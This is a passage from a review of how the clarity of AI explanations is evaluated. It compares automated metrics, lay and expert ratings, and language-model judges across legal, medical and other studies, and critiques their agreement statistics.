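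The experiment was much more controlled than real use. The AI followed one simple rule and was never wrong, and the heatmaps were misplaced in a regular way. Real explanation methods can make less regular errors, and the usual deletion metrics may not measure the same thing as overlap. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none.

### Metrics trained on people's ratings

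If existing metrics don't match readers' judgements well, developers can train new ones on those judgements, as Kazmierczak and colleagues did with the PASTA-score. The wording of the questions put to raters matters. Of the six questions in their study, one asked whether the explanation was consistent with how the rater would explain the prediction, which is about plausibility, and another asked whether it was easy to understand. Ratings averaged 2.83 out of 5 on the first and 3.46 on the second, so on average raters found the explanations clearer than they found them convincing.

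The table shows how computed scores correlated with the answers. Ranges cover different versions of the metric and both Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients. The last two rows show only Spearman's coefficient.

| Score | How I would explain it | Easy to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness metrics | −0.05 to 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.08 |
| Sparseness (how concentrated the heatmap is) | −0.14 to −0.13 | −0.08 |
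| Sensitivity (how much it changes when the image changes slightly) | −0.33 to −0.25 | −0.19 to −0.16 |
| PASTA-score, best version | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| One human rater | 0.84 | 0.72 |

The near-zero results for faithfulness metrics mean that a good faithfulness score is almost useless as a guide to clarity. This isn't a defect in the metrics if, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people can't judge faithfulness. The result for sparseness is more awkward, since concentrated heatmaps are supposed to be simpler, yet people found them very slightly harder to understand.

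The PASTA-score is clearly the best of the computed scores for plausibility. Its lead is much smaller for clarity, where it reached 0.25 and sensitivity, which did not learn from any ratings, reached 0.19 (ignoring the sign). Kazmierczak and colleagues note that raters agreed less about clarity, which made it harder to learn. The figures for one human rater are inflated because the researchers compared each rater with the most common of five answers, including the rater's own.

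A user of the PASTA-score also has to check which question it was trained on. The researchers used the version for "how I would explain it", which predicts plausibility rather than clarity, in all their demonstrations, including choosing the best explanation method for each image.

The score may not carry over to other readers and explanations, partly because the raters were all aged 19 to 37 and based in India. They were also trained in explanation methods and had weekly meetings to clear up confusion, so by the end they were hardly typical lay readers.

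The second is how the score handles new methods. The correlations in the table come from images and methods outside the training data, so they already reflect some ability to generalise. Kazmierczak and colleagues also compared the score with an earlier benchmark on three methods, two of them absent from the training data. They say the rankings agree, and both put the same method last, but the earlier benchmark ranks RISE first and GradCAM second, while the PASTA-score puts GradCAM slightly ahead (3.15 against 3.11). The earlier benchmark also relied on a model that imitates people.

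The third reason is the football experiment by Stradiotti and colleagues, in which an adapted PASTA-score did little better than guessing. They had retrained it on football ratings, so a lack of relevant training data can't fully account for the result. However, they had also removed the part that processes images, because their explanations were lists of features. The experiment shows that the method doesn't transfer easily to another kind of explanation, but not that the original score fails on images.

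Goodhart's law applies to trained metrics too. When Kazmierczak and colleagues generated heatmaps purely to maximise the PASTA-score, the heatmaps marked areas that did not affect the prediction and left out others that did. The researchers recommend balancing the score against the model's behaviour.

### Metrics that did track people

When Schuff and colleagues grouped the measures that rose and fell together, the metrics that compared each system's answer with the known correct answer fell into the same group as people's ratings of whether the answer was correct. This agreement makes sense, since both assessed correctness, and each question had a right answer.

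Some explanation metrics also did reasonably well. Two components of the leaderboard's joint score, and a separate score for whether the chosen sentences contain the system's answer, fell into the same group as the ratings of helpfulness and usability. The joint score itself, which decides the ranking, did not. Developers may therefore have been competing on the wrong metric when better ones were available, although a grouping based on fifteen systems is tentative.

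Readability formulas can also track some judgements. In *ELI-Why* (2025), people judged which educational background explanations written by language models seemed to suit. The researchers compared these judgements with the explanations' scores on Flesch Reading Ease, a relative of the Flesch-Kincaid formula. The correlation ratio, which measures how strongly categories and numbers are related on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.425, so differences between the categories accounted for about 18% of the variation in the scores. The researchers say that the automated scores agree well with people, which is generous. The correlation ratio also doesn't show whether the scores changed steadily with education.

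Even so, 0.425 is a much better result than the 0.16 that Cachola and colleagues found for Flesch-Kincaid. The two figures are different statistics for different texts, and the readers were asked different questions. Long words and sentences may affect readers' guesses about whom a text is written for more than they affect how easy readers find it, because a reader can be at ease with a long word that the text explains.

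The strongest link between an automated metric and people's ratings is in *OpenVAM* (2026), which concerns systems that predict which parts of an image will attract attention and explain why in words. It compares the metric, JScore, with people's average ratings of 200 explanations from two models. Spearman's correlation was 0.71 overall, 0.68 for one model and 0.62 for the other, so part of the pooled figure probably comes from the difference between the models. More importantly, the correlation was similar across three kinds of image, at 0.69 for natural photographs, 0.73 for online shopping and 0.66 for web pages and app screens. Liedeker and colleagues tested their metrics for this kind of stability and didn't find it.

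A correlation of 0.7 makes JScore useful for comparing models, as the researchers recommend, but they still treat people's ratings as the main test. The raters had an easier job than loan applicants, because anyone can tell from a picture of a shop page whether "the red button stands out" is a sensible reason, while an applicant can't look inside the bank's network. The raters also judged overall quality, so they would probably have given a low rating to a reason that was clear but wrong.

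## Automated metrics compared with experts' judgements

Most of these comparisons used lay raters, which makes sense for a letter to a loan applicant. But many explanations are read by professionals, such as a loan officer who has to approve a refusal or a doctor who is deciding on treatment. Researchers therefore have to compare metrics with these readers' judgements too.

### Who counts as a domain expert

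A domain expert needs current practice in the field as well as training. A banker who qualified twenty years ago and then moved into marketing may not know how her former colleagues assess applications today. Familiarity with the particular task also matters, since an officer who lends to farms may never have handled a credit card application.

Researchers often use the word "expert" loosely. *Is Explanation All You Need?* (Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 15 experts, all AI researchers, about explanations of why a text is hateful. On average, they rated their own expertise in research on abusive language at 2.47 out of 5, between "advanced beginner" and "competent". The seven experts who judged explanations of automatic controllers for greenhouses, buildings and a chemical plant in *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) were four control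 engineers, one mathematician and two psychologists. *Bridging the Trust Gap* (Yesmin, Shirmin and Bristy, 2026) surveyed 14 healthcare professionals in Bangladesh about a system that estimates the risk of complications in pregnancy. Only three specialised in obstetrics and gynaecology, and all had less than five years' experience.

Ratings like these can still be useful. For example, a psychologist may be a good judge of whether a text is well organised, but her rating doesn't show what a greenhouse operator would find clear.

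### Why experts may read differently

The most obvious difference is vocabulary. A loan officer can read "DTI 0.54" faster than a full sentence about how large an applicant's debts are for her income. *Rethinking Explainable Disease Prediction* (2025) had three doctors and a language model score explanations from 1 to 10 on several criteria, including whether the explanation is "easy for doctors to understand and analyze". This criterion allows for specialist vocabulary by naming doctors as the readers. Explanations lose points for "excessive jargon", but a doctor will presumably tolerate more of it than a patient.

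An automated score can handle vocabulary much more crudely. *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"* (2026) describes scores for legal, medical and financial texts that use pattern matching. An explanation gets full marks for "answer clarity" if it states its answer in one of the expected forms, and full marks for terminology if it contains more than five terms from a specialist word list. The paper states that these scores check structure, not meaning. A refusal letter containing six banking terms from the list would get full marks for terminology even if loan officers could not understand it.

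Experts also know more before they start reading. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested people without expertise in the subjects of the questions, although some happened to know how to solve a particular one and could check the AI's answer without any explanation. People who were somewhat familiar with the problem did best with an explanation that gave arguments for and against the answer, and the least helpful explanation for them was a summary of the AI's reasoning. But people who had no idea how to solve the problem did much better with that summary than with the answer alone. This is only indirect evidence about experts, though the gap in knowledge between a loan officer and an applicant is probably larger than the gaps between these participants.

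Finally, professions have standards for what counts as a reason. A loan officer would reject an applicant's postcode as a reason for a lending decision, however clearly the bank worded it. Lawyers are especially strict, because a legal reason has to connect the facts of the case to the law.

### Passages from human rights cases

Namazov and colleagues tested explanations of a model that takes the facts of a case at the European Court of Human Rights and predicts whether the Court found a violation. Each explanation consisted of passages from the case that supposedly led to the prediction. One method, MaRC, searches for a small set of connected passages that keep the model's confidence high on their own and lower it when removed. The other, ISR, tries many combinations of scoring methods and passage lengths, and chooses the passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

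A legal expert then read the passages that each method picked for ten cases, without the surrounding text. Five cases concerned the right to a fair trial and five the right to respect for private and family life. For each case, the expert judged whether the passages supported the finding of a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that one had occurred. The table compares these judgements with the faithfulness scores, on scales where higher is better.

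| | Random choice | ISR | MaRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Cases that failed both of the expert's tests | not rated | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

MaRC had the best scores of the nine methods compared, but the expert still rejected most of its explanations. The main complaint was that the passages were incomprehensible. In a Russian case about a disputed flat, ISR picked out 25 fragments such as "sold the" and "paid rub", which the expert called random words. MaRC's passages were longer but still broken up. It selected 168 passages for the ten cases. A second legal expert doing the same task by hand selected 91, with about a quarter less text in total. That expert marked whole paragraphs or long stretches and kept the order of events, which matters a great deal in judging whether a trial was fair.

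The scores and the expert may both be right. If the model relies on scattered fragments, a faithful explanation will consist of scattered fragments, which a lawyer will find useless. MaRC's high scores are also less impressive than they look, because it searches for passages with almost the same properties that the two metrics measure. In a different test, Namazov and colleagues removed equal shares of the text according to each method and retrained the model, and neither MaRC nor ISR performed best.

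In this small study, one person judged ten cases. The questions were about legal support, not clarity, although the comments show clearly that clarity was the problem. The passages are also harder to read without their context than when highlighted in the full document. The researchers say they couldn't afford more, since the expert work cost thousands of euros. During the preparatory rounds, each expert spent about an hour on each decision.

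Because of that cost, the researchers also tried language models as judges. Three models answered the expert's two questions about 30 sets of passages, ten from each method and ten from the second expert. Llama 3.1 had the highest agreement with the expert, a kappa of 0.40 on sufficiency (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71). On support, its kappa was 0.29 and Gemma 2's was −0.23. When the researchers added the expert's verdicts on four similar cases as examples, Gemma's kappa on sufficiency rose from −0.03 to 0.20, but Llama's fell to 0.30. With so few documents, most of these differences could be due to chance. All three models are also far behind current ones, so the results are a poor guide to how well a language model could judge now.

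All three models agreed with the expert that the fragments about the Russian flat did not support a violation. But in one run, Gemma's stated reason was that the fragments described a property dispute and eviction proceedings, and that these did not interfere with private or family life. It had apparently pieced together a story from text that a lawyer found unreadable. A model that can do this may rate explanations as clear when people find them incomprehensible.

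### Lawyers' ratings and similarity to a reference

Nair and Anish (2026) asked lawyers directly about the clarity of explanations from their system, *Vichara*. It reads documents from Indian appeal cases, predicts whether the court granted the appeal, and explains the prediction under fixed headings for the facts, the legal issues, the law, the reasoning and the conclusion. They ran it with four language models. Three practising advocates with seven to eight years' experience rated 25 explanations from each model on a five-point scale. Nair and Anish also computed how similar the generated explanations were to ones that legal experts had written for the same cases.

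The table shows the lawyers' average clarity ratings and three of the computed scores on the larger of the two datasets, which has 3,044 cases.

| Language model | Clarity (lawyers) | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.57 | 3.2 | 38.6 | 82.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.11 | 2.7 | 35.8 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.44 | 7.1 | 38.7 | 81.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.43 | 3.1 | 32.1 | 81.6 |

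Qwen had the highest score on most of the seven metrics, including BLEU and ROUGE-1, but the lawyers rated its explanations more than a point lower for clarity than GPT-4o mini's. A developer who chose a model by BLEU would have picked one of the two models whose explanations the lawyers found least clear. Nair and Anish conclude that automatic metrics don't fully capture the quality of explanations.

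BERTScore is a partial exception. It ranks the models in the same order as the lawyers do, except that the top two are swapped, and it does the same on the smaller dataset. This is weak evidence, because the four scores are within 1.4 points of each other and about one random ordering in six would match the lawyers' order at least as well. The result is consistent with the earlier finding that embedding metrics correlate better than word-matching metrics with lay ratings of clarity.

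The comparison is also a somewhat unfair test of the metrics. As Nair and Anish point out, the reference explanations differ from Vichara's in form and level of detail. A good explanation could therefore get a low score for following Vichara's headings. The lawyers' clarity scale is a problem too, because it combines readability with logical coherence and how well the text communicates the rationale for the decision. A lawyer who understood every sentence but thought the argument was bad could reasonably have marked it down.

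The survey on hateful texts gives stronger support to BERTScore. Di Bonaventura and colleagues prompted or trained four language models in several ways, then ranked the resulting systems by eight metrics and by participants' ratings.

| Metric | Correlation with ratings, implicit hate | Correlation with ratings, other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| METEOR | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| ROUGE | 0.50 | 0.86 |
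| BLEU | 0.27 | 0.11 |

These correlations are high, but there are good reasons not to read them as evidence about clarity, which none of the questions covered. Participants rated explanations against a reference on a three-point scale, which is much the same task as the metrics perform. They gave ratings only when they accepted the reference as correct, and they rejected about 39% of the references.

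A metric can also rank systems correctly when all of them are poor. Before seeing any examples, participants expected a system that explains its classifications to be useful and fairly trustworthy. After seeing the examples, their ratings fell by 48% for usefulness and 64% for trustworthiness. BERTScore did not reflect this drop, since it tended to score the explanations higher than people did.

Word matching sometimes agrees better with experts' judgements. *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026) compared BLEU and a version of ROUGE with clinicians' rankings of reports on dental scans, and found correlations of 0.53 to 0.56 in absolute value. But these reports describe scans rather than explain a model's decisions. They also use standard terms for a fixed set of findings, so a missing word often means a missing finding. This is less true of explanations,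 which can give the same reason in many ways. Even for reports, the researchers consider expert scoring essential for safety and correctness.

Other medical evidence is hard to interpret. Cho and Choi (2025), in *Evaluating Causal Explanation in Medical Reports with LLM-Based and Human-Aligned Metrics*, scored reports that explain a diagnosis and concluded that BERTScore and cosine similarity (another embedding metric) diverge from experts' assessments. But in one task, the experts' scores for five systems ranged only from 0.682 to 0.694, so there was almost no difference for a metric to track. In the other task, which had three systems, BERTScore was highest for the system that the experts ranked second, while cosine similarity ranked all three in the same order as the experts. Cho and Choi note that they had few reviewers and did not measure how much the reviewers agreed.

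### How far experts agree with each other

A metric can match experts' judgements only if the experts agree with one another. The table shows what is known about expert agreement in the studies above, from highest to lowest, with the clinicians last because their study has no agreement statistic.

| Study | Raters | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namazov and colleagues, preparatory round | 4 legal experts | Whether a passage supports a violation | Alpha 0.73 (MaRC), 0.53 (ISR) |
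| Nair and Anish | 3 advocates | Clarity | Kappa 0.66 |
| Di Bonaventura and colleagues | 15 AI researchers | Explanations of hateful texts | Alpha 0.38 |
| Naagarajan and colleagues | 7 engineers and others | Clarity | Alpha 0.26 |
| Yesmin and colleagues | 14 clinicians | Clarity | Standard deviation 1.10 to 1.61 |

The three advocates' kappa of 0.66 counts as substantial agreement on Landis and Koch's scale. It understates how close their ratings were, because this version of kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement. But agreement was also easier to reach because the advocates had similar careers in the same legal system, had a written description of each point on the scale, and were rating explanations that varied a lot in quality. The explanations from GPT-4o mini therefore seem to have been clear to advocates like these, although a larger group might have agreed less.

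The engineers, mathematician and psychologists agreed much less. Their alpha for clarity was 0.26, which contradicts the "strong consensus" that Naagarajan and colleagues describe in their main text. The average clarity rating was 3.43 out of 5. Clinciu and colleagues found a slightly higher alpha of 0.32 among lay raters, after dropping the most contested texts. The experts agreed even less on accuracy, with an alpha of 0.12.

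One of their examples shows why people might disagree. A greenhouse controller turns on the heating at 05:30, and an older method's explanation is that the temperatures inside and outside are low. The explanation from the researchers' own method is that the forecast is for 5°C outside and no sun, and that without heating the greenhouse would fall to 17.5°C by 10:30, below the 18°C limit. It adds that heating has usually followed a drop in the outside temperature after about two hours. Someone checking the controller's logic may find the longer explanation much clearer, but an operator who has to act in the next minute may not. Naagarajan and colleagues similarly attribute the low agreement to theorists wanting mathematical rigour and practitioners wanting simplicity.

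They argue that experts agree more when they compare two explanations. The experts preferred the new method to two established ones in 62% to 71% of comparisons, depending on the question. This shows that the experts liked the new method better, but not that they agreed with each other. If every expert had a 68% chance of preferring it each time, two experts would make the same choice in only 56% of cases, compared with 50% if they chose at random. The questions were about causes, timing and usefulness for decisions, so the answers don't show which explanation was clearer.

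The expert comparisons also left out the most informative case. The researchers scored the greenhouse explanations for faithfulness, meaning how far each statement matches the current readings and data from the controller. Their method scored 0.31, and a simpler method they built for comparison scored a perfect 1.00. They argue that their method scores low because it cites forecasts, which don't appear in the current readings. That is plausible, but the experts never compared these two methods, so nobody knows which they would have preferred.

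The clinicians in Bangladesh rated clarity for three cases, with averages of 3.14, 3.14 and 2.86 out of 5. The standard deviation for the low-risk case was 1.61, compared with about 1.41 if equal numbers had chosen each point on the scale. Many clinicians must therefore have given very high or very low ratings, so an average of 3.14, which suggests moderate clarity, describes few of them.

The same clinicians preferred an explanation that combined simple medical rules with a list of important features in 30 of 42 choices. However, Yesmin and colleagues report a clarity figure for each case but not for each kind of explanation, so we cannot tell whether the clinicians found the preferred explanation clear or only better than the alternatives, one of which was just a risk score with minimal context.

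Some disagreement among experts reflects real differences between cases or between people. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) studied why human rights lawyers pick out different passages as the reasons for the same outcome. The law may allow several interpretations, as when the judges split. The lawyers may also expect different outcomes, or one of them may already know the case. To test these last two possibilities, the researchers asked each lawyer to predict the outcome and say how familiar the case was.

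If the alpha of 0.26 is a fair estimate of one expert's reliability, the average of seven experts' judgements has a reliability of about 0.71, which is good enough for a rough comparison of explanations. But this calculation treats all disagreement as noise. If engineers find an explanation clear and psychologists don't, anyone who calls it "clear to experts" needs to specify which experts.

### A score built from experts' criteria

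*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt so far to bring experts' standards into an automated score. The researchers worked with five medical experts, three cosmologists and two psychologists on seven tasks, such as predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), classifying exploding stars and recognising emotions in online comments. For each task, an AI research tool drafted a list of criteria from the literature. The experts then removed wrong or irrelevant criteria, added missing ones and revised the list until they were satisfied. One criterion for sepsis is that being over 65 makes a patient more susceptible.

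A language model then scores an explanation in three stages:

1. It splits the explanation into separate claims.
2. It discards claims that the patient's data don't support or that don't help to explain the prediction, and groups the rest by criterion.
3. It labels how well each group matches its criterion: complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0).

Each claim gets the best score of any group it belongs to. Discarded claims get 0. The final score is the average over all the claims:

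T-FIX score = (sum of the claims' scores) / (number of claims)

Suppose an explanation makes four claims: the patient is 72, she has a high temperature, she seems anxious, and she is at high risk of sepsis. The claim about age fully matches a criterion and scores 1. The claim about temperature scores 0.5, because the relevant criterion requires at least two symptoms. Anxiety matches no criterion, and the last claim only repeats the prediction, so both score 0. The T-FIX score is the average, 1.5 / 4, or about 0.38.

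This improves on comparing words with a reference text. The experts do most of their work once, and anyone can then score new explanations without them. The criteria also capture what a professional would accept as a reason, which neither BLEU nor a deletion metric does. Scores varied widely by task, with explanations from six recent language models getting between 0.30 and 0.56 for sepsis but up to 0.92 for emotions.

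The score's construction is better supported than its match with experts' judgements. Havaldar and colleagues checked 211 of the alignment scores by hand and found the language model's labels 92% accurate. But the checkers were the researchers, doctoral students in machine learning whom the experts had taught. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.405, on the border between fair and moderate. Kappa can be low even when accuracy is high, because two people will agree most of the time by chance if nearly all the labels look right. This value still means the checkers had trouble agreeing on which labels were wrong.

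The experts reviewed only 10 to 20 claims per task, in interviews. They largely agreed with the labels but raised some objections. The heart specialist found a claim that treated a 30-year-old as being of "advanced age". The surgeon found descriptions of tissue that wasn't in the picture. The sepsis expert pointed out that doctors are more flexible than rigid scoring rules, and that a risk factor is different from a sign that the patient has the disease. Havaldar and colleagues say experts should also check the scoring in future work.

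T-FIX also leaves out faithfulness by design. A model could predict sepsis from some quirk of the hospital's records, write an explanation that cites age and temperature, and still score highly. The researchers found that the score was mostly unrelated or only weakly related to whether the model's predictions were right. They infer that the best models don't rely on expert reasoning, but the result doesn't establish this because the score covers only what a model writes.

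The score also doesn't measure completeness. An explanation consisting only of "the patient is 72" gets a perfect 1.0, although no doctor would consider it adequate. The researchers note that most good explanations use three to five criteria, but they measured the range of criteria across a whole dataset, not in each explanation.

T-FIX also does not measure clarity, although some of the experts complained that explanations were unclear. The cosmologists found some of the wording vague. The heart specialist objected that some claims packed in too much and that two statements about heart rhythm were nearly identical. The formula can even reward repetition. If the sepsis explanation above also said that the patient is over 65, it would have five claims with a total of 2.5, and its score would rise from 0.38 to 0.50, even though the doctor would learn nothing new from the extra sentence.

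## Language models as judges in place of experts

T-FIX uses a language model to compare explanations with criteria that experts approved. Many researchers go further and ask a language model to judge the explanations itself. Such a model, called a language-model judge or LLM-as-a-judge, can rate thousands of explanations in an afternoon for a small fraction of what experts charge. The three models that read passages from human rights cases were judges of this kind.

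### How a judge works

A judge is an ordinary language model with a prompt. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, give a typical one for rating the coherence of news summaries. It contains:

- the task, which is to rate one summary on one quality;
- a definition of coherence, in the same words that human raters had received;
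- a rubric that describes each score from 1 ("a heap of unrelated fragments") to 5 (sentences that flow naturally);
- the steps to follow, such as checking whether the sentences build on each other;
- the article and the summary;
- a form with a blank for the score.

A bank could replace the definition with "how easy this letter is for a loan applicant to understand" and keep the rest of the structure.

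The model could simply write a number, but Haldar and colleagues use the probabilities that it gives to each of the five scores:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

If a letter gets a 3 with probability 0.1, a 4 with probability 0.5 and a 5 with probability 0.4, the score is 4.3, which rounds to 4.

Judges can also give a pass or a fail, or compare two explanations of the same decision and pick the better one. Pairwise comparison removes the need to define what a score of 3 means, but it can't show that both explanations are unclear. Haldar and colleagues cite experiments in which judges' verdicts depended on the order of the two texts, on their style, or on whether the judge had written one of them. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) took the usual precautions in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, a study of explanations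 for doctors. They randomised the order, sent a separate request for each criterion, and used a judge (GPT-4o) from a different company than the model that wrote the explanations.

Researchers now use language-model judges to predict experts' reactions. In *NEURON*, Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026) built a system that predicts whether a patient with acute heart failure will die in hospital and writes an explanation for clinicians. They had a judge rate whether a clinician would find the explanation medically sensible and coherent. The written explanations scored 0.85 and a plain feature list scored 0.71. When these scores were averaged with those for faithfulness, usefulness and "sensemaking", the results were 0.81 and 0.56. They call these metrics "human-aligned" and conclude that the written explanations are excellent for clinical interpretability.

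No clinician rated the explanations, although the researchers plan a study with clinicians next. Most of the lead comes from sensemaking (0.79 against 0.27), which they define partly as constructing an interpretive narrative, something a feature list can hardly do. Each average comes from 30 runs on the same patient's data, so the narrow margins of error don't show how the scores would vary between patients.

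### Where judges match experts

The best evidence for using language models as judges comes from *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that proposes ideas for AI research. Three experts scored 72 ideas on six qualities, including importance, novelty and soundness, without knowing which system had produced each idea. The experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another. Of the five models tested as judges, the strongest, GPT-6 Astra, had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts, and the weakest, Qwen3.8-27B, had 0.43. Stronger models agreed more with the experts, so disappointing results with older judges are a poor guide to how well current ones perform.

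How well the judge did depends on what the 0.59 measures. If it is the judge's average correlation with each expert separately, the judge did as well as another expert would have. If it is the judge's correlation with the experts' average score, a high value was easier to reach, because an average is less noisy. By the attenuation formula, one of these experts would have a correlation of about 0.64 with the average of the other two. But with only 72 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.59 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.7, so the judge may well be as good as an expert in either case.

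Clarity had little influence on this comparison because it was one of six aspects of a single quality score. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues had the same ideas written out in more detail. For one version of their system, the average soundness score rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, while scores for the ideas' contribution hardly changed. They conclude that soundness and quality scores depend mainly on how detailed the description is. A judge with the same tendency could rate a longer refusal letter higher even if applicants found it harder to read. People can have this tendency too, as the raters of the forecasts did.

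Haldar and colleagues' results bear more directly on clarity. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rated 1,600 news summaries that three experts in summarisation and five crowd workers had already rated. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha between each source of ratings and the experts' median rating. The last column shows how well one expert agreed with the median of the other two.

| Criterion | Crowd workers | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | One expert |
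|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Consistency with the article | −0.35 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Relevance | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Fluency | −0.39 | −0.38 | −0.19 | 0.57 |

On the first three criteria, a researcher who can't afford experts would do much better with either judge than with crowd workers. The result for coherence is especially encouraging, because coherence covers whether the sentences connect and are easy to follow. The crowd workers also gave nearly interchangeable scores on all four criteria, whereas the judges distinguished between the criteria about as much as the experts did, although they grouped them differently.

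The judges agreed poorly with the experts on fluency, meaning whether individual sentences are well formed. The experts' median rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries, and Gemma matched the experts' score on only 13%. Haldar and colleagues suspect their rubric was the cause, because it takes off points for formatting problems and the summaries were all in lower case, which evidently didn't bother the experts. The judges' rankings of the summaries still had a modest positive correlation with the experts' (0.25 for Gemma and 0.30 for Qwen), so much of the disagreement was about where on the scale a summary belonged.

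### Ranking methods and rating single explanations

A judge can agree with experts on how methods rank or on individual explanations. Suppose a bank compares two ways of writing refusal letters, and both the loan officers and the judge choose method A's letter for 70 of 100 applications. They agree that method A is better, but if their choices are otherwise unrelated, they will choose the same letter for only about 58 applications. The bank could use this judge to choose a method, but not to find the letters that need rewriting.

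In Yeo and colleagues' study, four specialists with at least ten years' experience compared pairs of explanations for 50 intensive care patients whose risk of death a model had predicted. One explanation in each pair drew on clinical concepts, such as worsening kidney injury, that the researchers' method had found inside the model. The other drew on a list of the most influential measurements. The table shows how often each kind of explanation won.

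| Criterion | Clinicians' majority (concepts–list, ties) | Judge (concepts–list, ties) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in clinical concepts | 39–4, 7 ties | 33–15, 2 ties |
| Usefulness for deciding next steps | 23–9, 18 ties | 32–18, no ties |
| Faithfulness to the source analysis | 4–4, 42 ties | 15–11, 24 ties |

The clinicians and the judge preferred the same method on the first two criteria. On faithfulness, the judge slightly favoured the concepts, while the clinicians were evenly split.

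For individual patients, the average kappa between a clinician and the judge was between −0.03 and 0.08, about what chance would produce. This doesn't necessarily mean the judge was poor, because the clinicians hardly agreed with one another either. Their kappa was 0.04 for reasoning and −0.06 for faithfulness, where one clinician declared 45 ties and another none. They agreed somewhat only on usefulness (0.18), and the judge's kappa with them on that criterion was −0.01. The judge was GPT-4o, an old model, so a current one might do better on usefulness.

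The researchers still found the judge useful for further comparisons that would have required the clinicians to read hundreds more pairs. In one of these, they removed the names of the concepts, and the explanations built on concepts then beat the list by only 24 to 23, which showed that most of the advantage had come from the names.

Agreement can also depend on how researchers measure it. In *RECITE*, Ro and Abbasi-Asl (2026) had a judge rate rewritten rules about who may join a clinical trial from 0 to 4, according to how closely they matched the official revision. The judge's weighted kappa with ten domain experts was 0.69, within the range that the experts reached with each other (0.53 to 0.82). But when Ro and Abbasi-Asl reduced the scores to acceptable (3 or 4) and unacceptable, kappa was only 0.29. Weighted kappa counts a one-point difference as a sixteenth of a four-point difference,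 so a 2 from the judge and a 3 from an expert are close to agreement, but they become a complete disagreement when the scores are reduced to two categories. Ro and Abbasi-Asl sensibly chose the finer scale for comparing models, but the lower figure is more relevant to a bank that wants to hold back every letter scoring below 3.

### Clarity, brevity and other matters of opinion

A judge can sometimes check whether an explanation names the right cause, but whether it is clear or too long depends on the reader. Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, tested language models as judges on both kinds of criterion. A language model explained why software had failed a test, and 12 people, mostly graduate students in computer science, graded 24 of the explanations pass or fail on four criteria. Three language-model judges did the same. The table shows averages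 over these three judges, and the last column gives Cohen's kappa calculated from those averages.

| Criterion | Passed by people | Passed by judges | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91% | 92% | 86% | 0.09 |
| Explains clearly how the failure arose | 78% | 93% | 74% | 0.00 |
| Gives usable next steps | 90% | 96% | 88% | 0.06 |
| Is brief | 58% | 90% | 58% | 0.03 |

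Porbeck and colleagues conclude that judges are a reliable substitute for people on every criterion but brevity, although the kappas are all close to zero. The agreement percentages are high, but a judge that passed every explanation would have agreed with people at least as often as these judges did on all four criteria. Grok-4.1-fast did pass every explanation on the next-steps criterion, which gave it 90% agreement.

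This may be due more to the sample than to the judges. At least half of the participants passed each explanation on every criterion except brevity, so the judges had no clearly bad explanations to catch. The participants had also read a short description of the real cause beforehand. Someone who doesn't yet know why the program failed might find the same explanation much less clear.

The scores did contain some useful information. Porbeck and colleagues added the judge's four verdicts to two automatic checks and tested whether the total predicted success in repairing the program. In one set of runs, DeepSeek-V3.2 fixed the bug 89% of the time with explanations scored in the top quarter, 34% with those in the bottom quarter, and 50% without an explanation. Bug difficulty may account for part of this gap, since an easier bug could be both easier to explain well and easier to repair. Because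 a model used the explanations, the result is weak evidence of what human programmers find clear.

Asking a judge several times doesn't replace asking several people. Porbeck and colleagues asked each judge for 12 verdicts per explanation. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast each gave 12 identical verdicts on clarity for 22 of the 24 explanations, while the 12 people were unanimous on only four. Averaging ratings from 12 people reduces the effect of any one person's quirks, but averaging 12 answers from one model leaves that model's quirks in place.

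A language model may also give "Your DTI is too high" a good score for clarity even though most applicants wouldn't understand it, because its training data covers most technical terms. It doesn't get tired of a long text either, which may help to explain why the judges were so lenient about length. Researchers can tell the model to answer as an applicant would, but its answer is then a prediction that only applicants' ratings can confirm. The comparisons of readability scores with people's ratings suggest that such predictions have some value, at least for summaries and general texts.

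### Validating a judge before it replaces experts

A judge has to meet the same conditions as any other proxy for clarity, such as a test on the right audience. These studies suggest a more specific procedure:

1. Give the experts and the judge the same question, the same explanations and the same background information.
2. Include explanations that should fail, such as a letter full of undefined abbreviations or one that gives no reason.
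3. Have at least three experts rate every explanation independently. In the summary study, alpha among the experts rose from 0.41 to 0.71 after a second round in which they corrected their ratings. Experts' first impressions are the better standard for clarity, because a reader of a real explanation doesn't get a second round.
4. Measure how well each expert agrees with the others, then measure the judge in the same way against the same number of experts.
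5. Compare the judge with crude alternatives, such as always giving the most common rating or rating by length.
6. Calculate agreement for the decision that the judge will make. Choosing between methods requires agreement on the ranking, preferably across more than two or three methods. Holding back individual letters requires agreement at the cut-off.
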